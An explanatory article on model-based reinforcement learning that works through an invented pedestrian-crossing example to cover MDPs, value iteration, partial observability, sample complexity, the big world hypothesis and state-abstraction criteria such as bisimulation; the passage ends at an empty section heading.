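# Model-based reinforcement learning with learned and simplified models of the environment

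## Agents, environments and models

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a car's driving software, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. Prediction is easy for a chess program because the rules of chess fix what each move does. Driving software approaching a pedestrian crossing has no such rules, so some of its predictions about the brakes, the wet road and the people on the kerb will be wrong. Much of the field's research aims at making good decisions despite these errors.

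In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well it is doing), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder than learning from labelled examples because nobody shows the agent the right action, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it, as in chess, where the result is known only at the end.

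A model of the environment, or world model, is anything that predicts the next state or observation, and usually the reward, from the current situation and an action. Planning means using a model to compute an action, or a whole rule of behaviour, without acting in the real environment.

### The crossing example

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing. Its situation has six components: the distance to the crossing (20 possible values), the speed (5), the light (red or green), a pedestrian (present or absent), the road (wet or dry) and the background (25 views of shopfronts, trees and sky, which don't affect anything else). That makes 20 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 25 = 20,000 situations.

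In each of them the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Braking works with probability 0.95 on a dry road and 0.80 on a wet one; when it fails, the car keeps its speed until the next step. The light changes and pedestrians come and go at random. The car receives a large penalty for driving onto the crossing against a red light or with a pedestrian on it, and a small penalty for every step of delay. The example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

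### States, policies and values

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, a format that came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of

- a set of states, here the 20,000 situations;
- a set of actions, here three;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
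- a discount factor γ (gamma), a number usually a little below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether it holds depends partly on what the state includes. If the state in the crossing example left out speed, the assumption would fail, because two cars 20 metres from the crossing, one at walking pace and one at full speed, would count as the same state, and only their earlier positions would distinguish them.

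A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. An agent following a policy receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its aim is to maximize the average of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a state under a policy is the average of that sum when the agent starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the same average when the agent starts in that state, takes that action, and follows the policy afterwards.

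Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and sets how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets γ as assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so its expected length is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives 20 steps, or two seconds, which is short for driving. A car at 50 km/h takes about seven seconds to cover 100 metres, so a collision that far ahead would count at roughly a fortieth of its full weight at γ = 0.95 and about half at γ = 0.99.

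Values obey a simple consistency condition, the Bellman equation. What a state is worth equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy it reads

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The expression inside the braces is the Q-value of action a, so V(s) is simply the largest Q-value in state s, and the best policy picks the action that attains it. For a fixed policy the same equation holds without the maximum, with the policy's own action in place of a.

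### Value iteration by hand

Because V appears on both sides of the equation, value iteration starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side from it, takes the result as a better guess, and repeats.

The calculation is impractical by hand with 20,000 states, so we use a three-state problem from Gammelli and colleagues. A shop can hold zero, one or two units of an item. Each day the owner may order more, up to a total of two, at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers then ask for zero units (probability 0.1), one unit (0.7) or two (0.2). The owner pays a penalty equal to the square of the difference between stock and demand. The textbook solves this for three days without discounting. To match the equation above, we treat costs as negative rewards and set γ = 0.9.

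The first guess is that every state is worth 0, so only the immediate reward matters. If the shop is empty, ordering nothing costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.5 on average in unmet demand. Ordering one unit costs 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.3 on average, where the first term is for the unit and the other two are for the cases of no customers and two customers. Ordering two units costs 3.1. The best choice is one unit, so the new guess for the empty shop is −1.3. The same calculation gives −0.3 for a shop with one unit and −1.1 for a full one, and ordering nothing is best in both cases.

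The second sweep adds the discounted value of the next state, using the values from the first sweep. If the empty shop orders one unit, it ends the day with that unit unsold with probability 0.1 and empty with probability 0.9. Its new value is −1.3 + 0.9 × (0.1 × −0.3 + 0.9 × −1.3) = −2.38. Ordering nothing would be worse, at −1.5 + 0.9 × −1.3 = −2.67. The third sweep repeats this calculation with the values from the second.

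| Sweep | Empty | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −2.38 | −1.38 | −1.62 |
| 3 | −3.35 | −2.35 | −2.54 |
| Limit | −12.10 | −11.10 | −11.29 |

The procedure converges when γ is below 1, because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. For the empty shop, the error is 10.8 after one sweep, 9.72 after two, 8.75 after three and about 0.06 after fifty.

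The policy settles much sooner than the values do. "Order one unit when empty, otherwise nothing" is already the best choice in the first sweep, when the values are off by a factor of nine or more, and it never changes afterwards. To choose well, an agent only needs to rank the best action first. This is the main reason it can hope to act well with a model that is wrong in many of its details.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

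So far we have assumed that the agent knows which state it is in, but often it does not. If a van is parked beside the crossing, the car's cameras cannot see a pedestrian behind it, even though the pedestrian is still part of the state. A problem like this is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

A policy that uses only the current image is not good enough when the image leaves out part of the state. For example, the pavement behind a van may be empty, or a child may be about to step out, and the image looks the same in both cases. An image from a second earlier may show the child walking behind the van. The agent therefore has to base its choice on the history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. In principle this restores the Markov property, because the history contains everything the agent could know. However, the history grows with each step,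 and hardly any history occurs twice.

Murphy describes several ways to summarise an agent's past observations. The crudest keeps only the last few, which is called frame stacking when they are camera images. A recurrent neural network, which updates an internal vector with each new observation, can in principle retain information for any length of time. The ideal summary is a belief state, which is updated by Bayes' rule and gives a probability for each possible hidden state, such as 70 per cent for "pedestrian behind the van". An agent that acted optimally on its belief state would do as well as one that remembered everything. However, computing exact belief states and the best policy for them is feasible only for small problems.

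### Learning with and without a model

Value iteration assumes the transition probabilities are known. For the crossing, a full table of them would have 1.2 billion entries, and an agent on a real road starts out knowing none of them.

Model-free methods skip the probabilities and learn values or a policy straight from experience. The classic case is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each real step, in which it took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in s′, it nudges the estimate:

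Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. Suppose the car's estimate for braking in some state is −5. It brakes, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state whose best estimate is −2. With γ = 0.9 the target is −1 + 0.9 × −2 = −2.8, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −4.78. The agent can then discard the observation, keeping a better estimate for braking but no record of where braking leads.

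Q-learning converges to the true Q-values of the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks suitably. It doesn't need a correct model, which is a large part of its appeal, and Gammelli and colleagues call model-free methods the most widely used class in the field. They also list the drawbacks. These methods need a great many interactions, which is a more serious problem on a road than in a video game, and they learn for only one reward function at a time. If the city decided that delays at crossings should count twice as heavily, the car's Q-values would all be out of date, even though brakes and pedestrians would behave as before.

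In model-based methods, the agent uses its experience to estimate the transition probabilities P and the reward function R, which do not depend on its policy, and then plans with the estimates. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models that act in an environment, feedback improves only the policy in model-free learning, whereas in model-based learning it also improves the model.

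Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as model-based reinforcement learning. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. With a model, the agent can return to the same state as often as it likes and try another action each time, whereas in the real world it must continue from wherever its last action left it. They also reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for agents that store a policy or value function for the whole state space. By this definition, AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, qualifies even though its model is the known rules of the game, but a robot that learns a model and plans afresh from each new state without storing a policy or value function does not. Gammelli and colleagues include that robot. This wider usage seems more practical, since a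 faulty learned model causes problems whether or not the agent stores a policy.

### The model-based loop

The basic method is a loop. The agent acts in the real environment, at first with a simple or random policy, and records each transition as a state, action, reward and next state. It fits a model to these records, plans with the model, and then acts on the plan, which produces new records.

When there are few states, the model can be fitted by counting. In the formula given by Moerland and colleagues, the estimated probability of reaching s′ from s by action a is the number of times that transition occurred divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. If the car has braked 40 times in a wet-road state and slowed down 31 times, its estimate of the chance that braking works is 31/40 = 0.775, against a true value of 0.80. When there are too many states for counting, a neural network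 or another statistical method uses the states the agent has visited to estimate what happens in those it has not.

An agent can plan with the fitted model in the background, computing a policy for all states before it needs one, as value iteration does. Or it can plan when it has to act, by simulating the consequences of various action sequences from the current state only, taking the first action of the best sequence, and planning again one step later.

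Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990, is the standard example of background planning. In its Q-learning version, the agent uses each real step both to apply the Q-learning update above and to update the model. It then draws states and actions from its past experience, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and applies the same update to these simulated transitions, perhaps dozens of times per real step. Each real observation therefore contributes to many more updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces learned world models back to two 1990 papers that did not cite each other, Sutton's on Dyna and one in which Jürgen Schmidhuber reached much the same design using recurrent neural networks.

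One pass through the loop is rarely enough. The first records come from the first policy, and a better plan will usually take the agent to places that policy seldom reached. For example, a car that has always crept up to crossings has no records of braking from full speed. Current work still repeats the loop. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes running a trained planner in the real environment, adding its successful and failed trajectories to the training data, adjusting the model, and training the planner again.

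Counting and planning are both easier when there are fewer states. A state abstraction, usually written φ, is a function that assigns each state to a group so that the agent can treat all the states in a group as one. For example, a driver in town attends to position, heading and speed and ignores what the pistons are doing. Gammelli and colleagues give a similar example, and add that the same simplification would be a mistake in a racing car, where the behaviour of the engine, tyres and suspension determines how fast the car can go. In the crossing example, the obvious abstraction ignores the 25 backgrounds.

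## Why no agent has a perfect model of a complex environment

Ignoring the backgrounds reduces the crossing example from 20,000 states to 800, and an agent with enough experience could learn an almost exact model of it. A real street can't be simplified that much. Unlike the shopfronts, the other cars, cyclists, parked vans and drivers' intentions all affect what happens next, so the agent can't ignore them.

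### Too many states

Every new variable multiplies the number of states. Suppose another car joins the scene and we describe it only by its distance (20 values) and speed (5 values). This multiplies the number of states by 100, from 20,000 to 2 million. The full table of transition probabilities has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, so it grows 10,000-fold. The last column below gives the time one sweep of value iteration takes on a computer that processes a trillion entries per second.

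| Other cars | States | Table entries | Time per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 | 2 million | 12 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 33 hours |
| 3 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 38 years |

Most of these entries are zero, because no car jumps from 100 metres away to 5 metres away in one step, and a sensible program would skip them. But the program would still need a value and an action for each of the 20 billion states, and a fourth car would increase the number of states to 2 trillion.

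Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe the difficulty in terms of computational complexity. Exact planning is P-complete in the number of states, which means that a computer can do it in polynomial time, but that it is among the hardest problems of that kind. Most computer scientists doubt that splitting such problems across many processors helps much. The number of states also grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables that describe the environment. In the paper's example, a robot picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. With ten objects that can each lie in 20 places, the robot faces about 10 trillion arrangements.

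### Too little data

The agent also has to learn the probabilities. Azar, Munos and Kappen worked out in 2013 how many samples this takes when the agent can try any action in any state as often as it likes, as it could in a simulator. To estimate the best Q-values to within ε, it needs a number of samples of order

|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula omits constants and logarithms. They also proved that no method can do better than this order in the worst case, and later work reached the same order for finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

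If γ = 0.95 and ε = 1 for the crossing, the discounted sum of rewards can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so this ε allows an error of 5 per cent of the maximum. The formula gives 20,000 × 3 × 8,000 = 480 million samples. At ten steps per second, collecting them takes a year and a half of nonstop driving. Looking further ahead takes more samples. At γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, and the same 5 per cent tolerance requires 2.4 billion samples, or almost eight years of driving. Adding one other car to the road multiplies both sample counts by 100.

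In this formula, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of transition probabilities grows with the square of that number. So in a large problem, an agent can find a good policy from far fewer observations than there are probabilities to estimate, and long before every entry in its model is accurate.

The formula assumes that an agent can choose its situations, but a car on a real road has to wait for them to arise, and the dangerous ones are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet's death rate per mile is F, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. At the human death rate, this chance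 falls to 5 per cent after 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers.

A fleet that has deaths must drive many more miles. Measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. A test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, 400 years for 8.8 billion and 500 years for 11 billion.

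*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates, and similar ones from the car industry, for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This barely affects the figures above, because the 275 million comes from the exact formula and the two larger figures assume about a hundred deaths each, which is more than enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

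Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That distance is long enough to measure the rate of injuries but not of deaths. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over it, and it is only 3 per cent of the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

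Kalra and Paddock were concerned with proving safety, but the same arithmetic applies to learning a model. Even 8.8 billion miles would give only one average rate, and a model must predict how the rate varies with speed, light and weather. An agent can practise responding to rare events in simulation, but it can't learn there how often they happen in reality, because a simulator produces them at whatever rate its designers chose.

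### What the agent cannot see

Fitting a model by counting transitions works only if the agent can record the state. Much of what matters on a road is hidden from the agent. For example, from 50 metres away, a driver who intends to stop for a pedestrian can look exactly like one who does not.

Observing what drivers do reduces an agent's uncertainty about their intentions but does not eliminate it. Suppose that 70 per cent of approaching drivers intend to stop, that 90 per cent of those slow down early, and that 20 per cent of the rest also slow down early for some other reason. If a driver slows early, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she intends to stop from 0.70 to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06) = 0.91. About 9 per cent of the drivers who slow early do not intend to stop. More computing power would not improve the prediction, because the agent cannot observe the driver's intention.

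The agent also has to learn the three percentages from records that don't include intentions, and hidden causes can leave several models equally consistent with the data. For example, if a child runs out from behind one parked van in a thousand, there might be a child behind 1 per cent of vans, a tenth of whom run out, or behind 10 per cent of vans, a hundredth of whom run out. Both models fit the record perfectly, but outside a school at the end of the day, with a child behind every van, the first predicts ten times as many emergencies as the second.

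The agent may also not know which environment it is in. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that history stays useful even when the agent observes the whole physical state, because past transitions help identify the dynamics. For example, a driver learns how a hired car brakes in the first few minutes of driving it.

There are too many possible histories for an agent to learn about each one separately, so it has to treat many different histories as the same. In the crossing example, a single step can go 16 ways even if we ignore the backgrounds: four combinations of action and result (braking can work or fail), times two for the light and two for the pedestrian. After 20 steps, which is two seconds, there are up to 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, histories.

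### Small differences and a changing world

A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 7 metres per second squared stops in 13.8 metres. If its tyres grip 10 per cent less than the model assumes, it needs 15.3 metres, and the extra 1.5 metres may carry it onto a pedestrian crossing.

More precise measurement helps little when errors grow exponentially. If an error of one centimetre doubles every second, it reaches about ten metres after ten seconds. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting position delays this by only about 3.3 seconds. Many things on a road, such as parked cars, are easy to predict, but errors often grow this way when people encounter each other. A pedestrian who reaches the kerb half a second earlier may cross in front of a car instead of behind it, after which events unfold very differently. A learned model also adds its own errors at each step of a rollout.

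The Markov decision process also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. In practice they can change. Kalra and Paddock mention that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Pooling those twenty years of records would have given a more precise estimate, but of a rate that no longer applied. An agent that keeps learning must constantly choose between recent data, which are scarce, and old data, which are out of date.

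Some changes in the environment are responses to the agent. The probability that a pedestrian steps into the road depends on what she expects the car to do. If driverless cars always stop, people may learn to walk out in front of them, and data collected before the cars arrived will not include this behavior. In principle, the designers could restore fixed probabilities by adding each person's expectations to the state, but those expectations are hidden and numerous. Modeling is even harder if other road users are also predicting the agent, because a perfect model of them would have to include their model of the agent, which includes their idea of the agent's model of them, and so on.

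### An agent smaller than its world

An agent of any design lacks the capacity to fully model other agents as complicated as itself. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton generalised this point as the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented at the University of Alberta in March 2023 (Amii, 2023). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their 2024 statement of the hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can't perceive the whole state, and it can't represent the value of every state or the best action in each one.

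The crossing example has 2 × 10²⁴ states with only ten other cars, an ordinary number for a town. Storing which of the three actions is best takes two bits per state, so the whole list would fill 500 billion one-terabyte drives.

A neural network can compress a model of the environment instead of storing it as a list, and some researchers expect it to compress a great deal. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If they are right, an agent with enough varied training might learn the rules that generate its world, and could then act well in places it has never seen.

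A compact description seems plausible for the rules of an environment, but much less so for their consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has compressed the correct value of every chess position into anything that short. An agent could know exactly how each car moves and still be unable to work out the best action for every arrangement of ten cars.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) distinguishes small worlds from big ones by how fast the learner's memory grows relative to the problem's complexity as the problem gets larger. In a small world, memory grows faster than complexity, and the learner's loss shrinks to zero. In a big world, memory grows no faster than complexity, and the learner's memory per state never increases. A bigger computer is therefore not enough to make a world small if the problems it is used for grow at least as fast.

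Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make a stronger claim, which holds for agents of any size. They treat the agent as part of its environment, as a pattern of cells is part of the grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated world that can carry out any computation. Such an environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it, and they prove that the agent faces a partially observable problem with infinitely many states. They conclude that an agent that stops learning is never optimal. The limit on capacity holds for any objective, but this conclusion depends partly on the one they chose, interactivity, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. An agent with a modest fixed task might lose little if it stopped learning.

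### Could an agent do without a model?

Because an accurate model is so hard to get, a designer might prefer to use none. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that simply react to what they perceive.

He has a good case for an agent with a single goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that someone who knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions learns n log m bits about it from being told the best policy for one reward function. This is exactly the space needed to write the policy down. For the crossing, it is 20,000 × log₂ 3, or about 31,700 bits (four kilobytes), which is tiny compared with a table of 1.2 billion probabilities.

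Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider instead an agent that can pursue many goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then reach this other state", or a choice between several such sequences. They assume that for every goal up to this depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices alone.

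The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that braking slows the car on a wet road, and the true value is 0.80. We ask the agent to brake on a wet road 100 times, and its first action determines which bet it takes. If it first holds its speed, it succeeds if the car slows down at most k times out of the 100. If it first accelerates, it succeeds if the car slows down more than k times. When k = 70, a competent agent accelerates, because the car will very likely slow down more than 70 times. When k = 90, it holds its speed. As we raise k, the agent switches bets near k = 80, so we can estimate the probability from its choices without looking inside it.

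The estimate P̂ that comes out of this satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For braking on a wet road with n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.057. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.08. Increasing the depth a hundredfold cuts the bound to a tenth. So an agent that is good at long tasks must, in this sense, contain a good model, and choosing a model-free method doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one.

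The result has conditions, and some of them matter a lot for driving:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, and the probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other. A fatal collision breaks this condition, since no sequence of actions leads back from it, so the theorem does not cover the transitions that a driver most needs to get right.
- The agent does not choose at random.
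- The goals take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If a child steps out with probability 1 in 10,000, then at n = 101 the estimate can be off by 0.0014, fourteen times the true value. An agent can therefore do very well by this standard and still know almost nothing about how often children step out.

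Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that do not meet the competence condition. In randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved with depth at about the rate in the formula. No one knows whether this holds in environments of realistic size. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses its model to plan.

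*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, with a somewhat larger error, as long as δ is below one half. Above that level, an agent could achieve half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between the two bets, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

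Cifuentes also extends the theorem to hidden states, with caveats he acknowledges. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can reach one without noticing. There is also no time limit, so moving at random is an optimal way to carry out either bet, and the agent needs to know the probabilities only to choose between them. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for delay could make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. Driving involves many hidden states and time limits, so this extension tells us little about cars.

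*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It proves that for any imperfect agent that acts on the current state alone, and any δ below 1, there is some depth at which the agent violates the competence condition on some goal. Richens and colleagues had pointed out that even a high failure rate allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the depth is large enough, but this result implies that no such agent can stay competent on every goal as the depth grows. Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds for a fixed depth, but it describes an agent that is about equally reliable everywhere, while real agents are good at some things and bad at others.

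Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. If the agent does well on the bets about that transition, its implied probability for it must be accurate, however the agent does on other transitions. Their bound is also much tighter when δ is small: for the wet-road example with n = 101 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.007 instead of 0.057. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is much more useful in a test environment that someone already understands than on an unfamiliar road.

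An agent with many goals ends up with a model that is accurate for some parts of its environment and poor for others, even if nobody designed it to have a model. Zhu describes a model as capturing only the properties of a system that matter for the model's purpose, as a weather model does with the atmosphere. A designer has to choose which properties to keep.

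## Which states can be merged, and what merging costs

A car at a crossing can ignore the background without driving any worse, but not the colour of the light. The theory of state abstraction is mostly an attempt to determine in advance which differences between states can be ignored, and to quantify the loss in performance when the merged states are similar but not identical.

### The abstract MDP

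An abstraction φ sorts the ground states into groups, but an agent can't plan with the groups until they have rewards and transition probabilities of their own. Abel and colleagues obtain these by averaging. Each ground state s has a weight ω(s) between 0 and 1, and the weights within a group add up to 1. For a group G, an action a and a next group G′,

R(G, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a)

P(G′ | G, a) = Σ ω(s) P(G′ | s, a)

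Both sums run over the states s in G, and P(G′ | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in G′. The result is an ordinary MDP with one state per group, called the abstract MDP. The agent solves it, for example by value iteration. Then, in the real problem, it finds the group containing its current state and takes the action that the abstract solution gives for that group.

The designer can choose the weights freely. Equal weights are the simplest choice. An agent that learns by counting transitions in effect weights each state by how often it visits that state. If the states in a group all have the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each group, the weights make no difference.

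### Five exact criteria

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the existing proposals for merging states into five criteria. The table below lists them from strictest to most permissive, so each criterion allows groups at least as large as the one above it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, lists which guarantees planning and Q-learning keep under each criterion.

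| Merge states that have the same... | Planning in the abstract MDP | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and probabilities of reaching each group | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| optimal Q-values | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| best action, with the same value | finds an optimal policy | may never settle, but ranks an optimal action first |
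| best action | can go wrong | can go wrong |

Merging states with the same rewards and transitions is known as bisimulation, or, in surveys such as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), as model-irrelevance abstraction. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it by two conditions. For any two merged states s and t and every action a,

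R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every group G

The second condition compares the chances of reaching groups, not individual states. Two situations at the crossing that differ only in their shopfronts may lead to different next situations, but they have the same probability of leading to each group. The idea goes back to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who asked in 1960 when a Markov chain with merged states is still a Markov chain.

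Merging bisimilar states preserves their values, as value iteration shows. It starts with every state at value 0, so merged states begin equal. Each sweep computes a state's new value from its rewards, its probabilities of reaching each group, and the groups' current values. These are the same for all states in a group, so their values stay equal after every sweep and in the limit. The same argument applies to any policy that chooses actions the same way in every state of a group, so the abstract MDP also gives the correct values for such policies, even when they are far from optimal.

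The criterion of equal Q-values under every policy allows slightly more merging. Suppose that braking in one state leads, whatever the car does afterwards, to a total reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability, and that braking in another always leads to −5. If the two states are otherwise alike, their Q-values are the same under every policy. Merging them with equal weights gives an abstract MDP that predicts 0 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and −5 half the time. This distribution is wrong for both states, but its mean is right, so the merge harms neither planning nor Q-learning. It would harm an agent that kept the merged model and later received a new reward function with an extra penalty for the −10 outcome.

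If merged states need only have the same *optimal* Q-values, the abstract MDP can be wrong about every policy except the best. Suppose two roads to the same town take equally long, but one runs along a cliff. On either road, one careless turn puts the car on the verge, and a perfect driver loses the same small amount of time steering back. On the cliff road, a second careless turn, made on the verge, takes the car over the edge. Optimal Q-values assume perfect driving after the first action, so every action taken on the road itself has the same optimal Q-value on both roads. The criterion therefore allows us to merge the roads, though not their verges. A driver who often makes careless turns should take the inland road, but can't learn this from the merged model.

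Merging states that share a best action and its value can keep Q-learning's estimates from settling. For example, the best action might be worth 5 in both of two merged states, while the other action is worth 1 in one state and 4 in the other. The agent keeps a single estimate for the other action, which drifts between 1 and 4 as the agent spends more time in one state or the other. This estimate settles only if the agent's behaviour during learning is fixed. But it never reaches 5, so the agent still ranks the right action first.

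Merging states only because they share a best action can keep an agent from finding the best policy, even when the merged states can still represent it. Jong and Stone (2005) show this with a four-state problem in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. From the start, going left gives no reward and leads to a good room, where either action gives 3 and ends the game. Going right gives 1 and leads to a poor room, where left gives 0 and right gives 1. The best total is 3, through the good room. Right is a best action in both rooms, so this criterion lets us merge them. Both actions at the start then lead to the same merged room, and going right gives 1 more, so the agent goes right and ends up with a total of 2.

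Walsh and colleagues give an example of how much the permissive criteria can shrink the state space. An agent moves on a grid whose states also include a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One useless action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. Merging by optimal Q-values removes the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for an action, even though an optimal agent never takes that action. Merging by the best action and its value removes both. With d = 100, the number of combinations of colour and counter falls from 10,000 to 100 under the first criterion and to 1 under the second. Merging by the best action alone also removes one of the agent's two coordinates, and the resulting plan fails.

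A drawback of the permissive criteria is that they all refer to Q-values or best actions, which an agent normally finds by solving the problem. Bisimulation, by contrast, can be checked using only the model.

### Partition refinement on the crossing

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted an algorithm for simplifying automata to find the largest groups of states that bisimulation allows. The algorithm starts with groups that are too large and splits them until both bisimulation conditions hold.

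At its lowest speed, the car covers one unit of distance per step, and one successful braking action stops it. The penalty is 1 for each step of delay and 300 for driving onto the crossing against a red light or with a pedestrian on it.

1. Group the states by their rewards. In most states, no action can take the car onto the crossing illegally within one step, so every action costs 1 and all these states form one huge group. The others split up according to the size of the expected penalty. For a car at its lowest speed, one unit from a red light, braking carries an expected penalty of 0.05 × 300 = 15 on a dry road and 0.20 × 300 = 60 on a wet one. Wet and dry therefore separate here at once.
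2. Check whether the states in each group have the same probability of reaching every other group. The huge group fails. From two units away on a dry road, the car that brakes arrives one unit from the line with probability 0.05, and on a wet road with probability 0.20 (leaving aside the chance that the light changes). From ten units away at the same speed it can't arrive there at all. The algorithm splits the group accordingly.
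3. Repeat the check with the new groups. Cars two units from the line now have groups of their own, so cars three units away separate next, and so on. The splits spread backwards from the crossing, one step of driving at a time, until a check finds nothing to split.

The algorithm never separates two states that differ only in background, because they have the same rewards in the first step and the same probability of reaching every group in all later steps. It therefore ends with at most 800 groups. Each check except the last creates at least one new group, so it needs at most 800 checks. Dean and Givan designed the algorithm to work directly on a description in terms of variables, without listing the states. For the crossing, it can drop the background immediately, because it can determine from the rules that this variable doesn't affect the other five.

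Merging down to 800 states leaves the agent's decisions exactly as good as before and shrinks the table of transition probabilities from 1.2 billion entries to 800 × 800 × 3 = 1.92 million. By the sample formula of Azar, Munos and Kappen, the agent then needs 19.2 million samples at γ = 0.95 instead of 480 million, which cuts the driving time from a year and a half to about 22 days.

### Merging wet roads with dry ones

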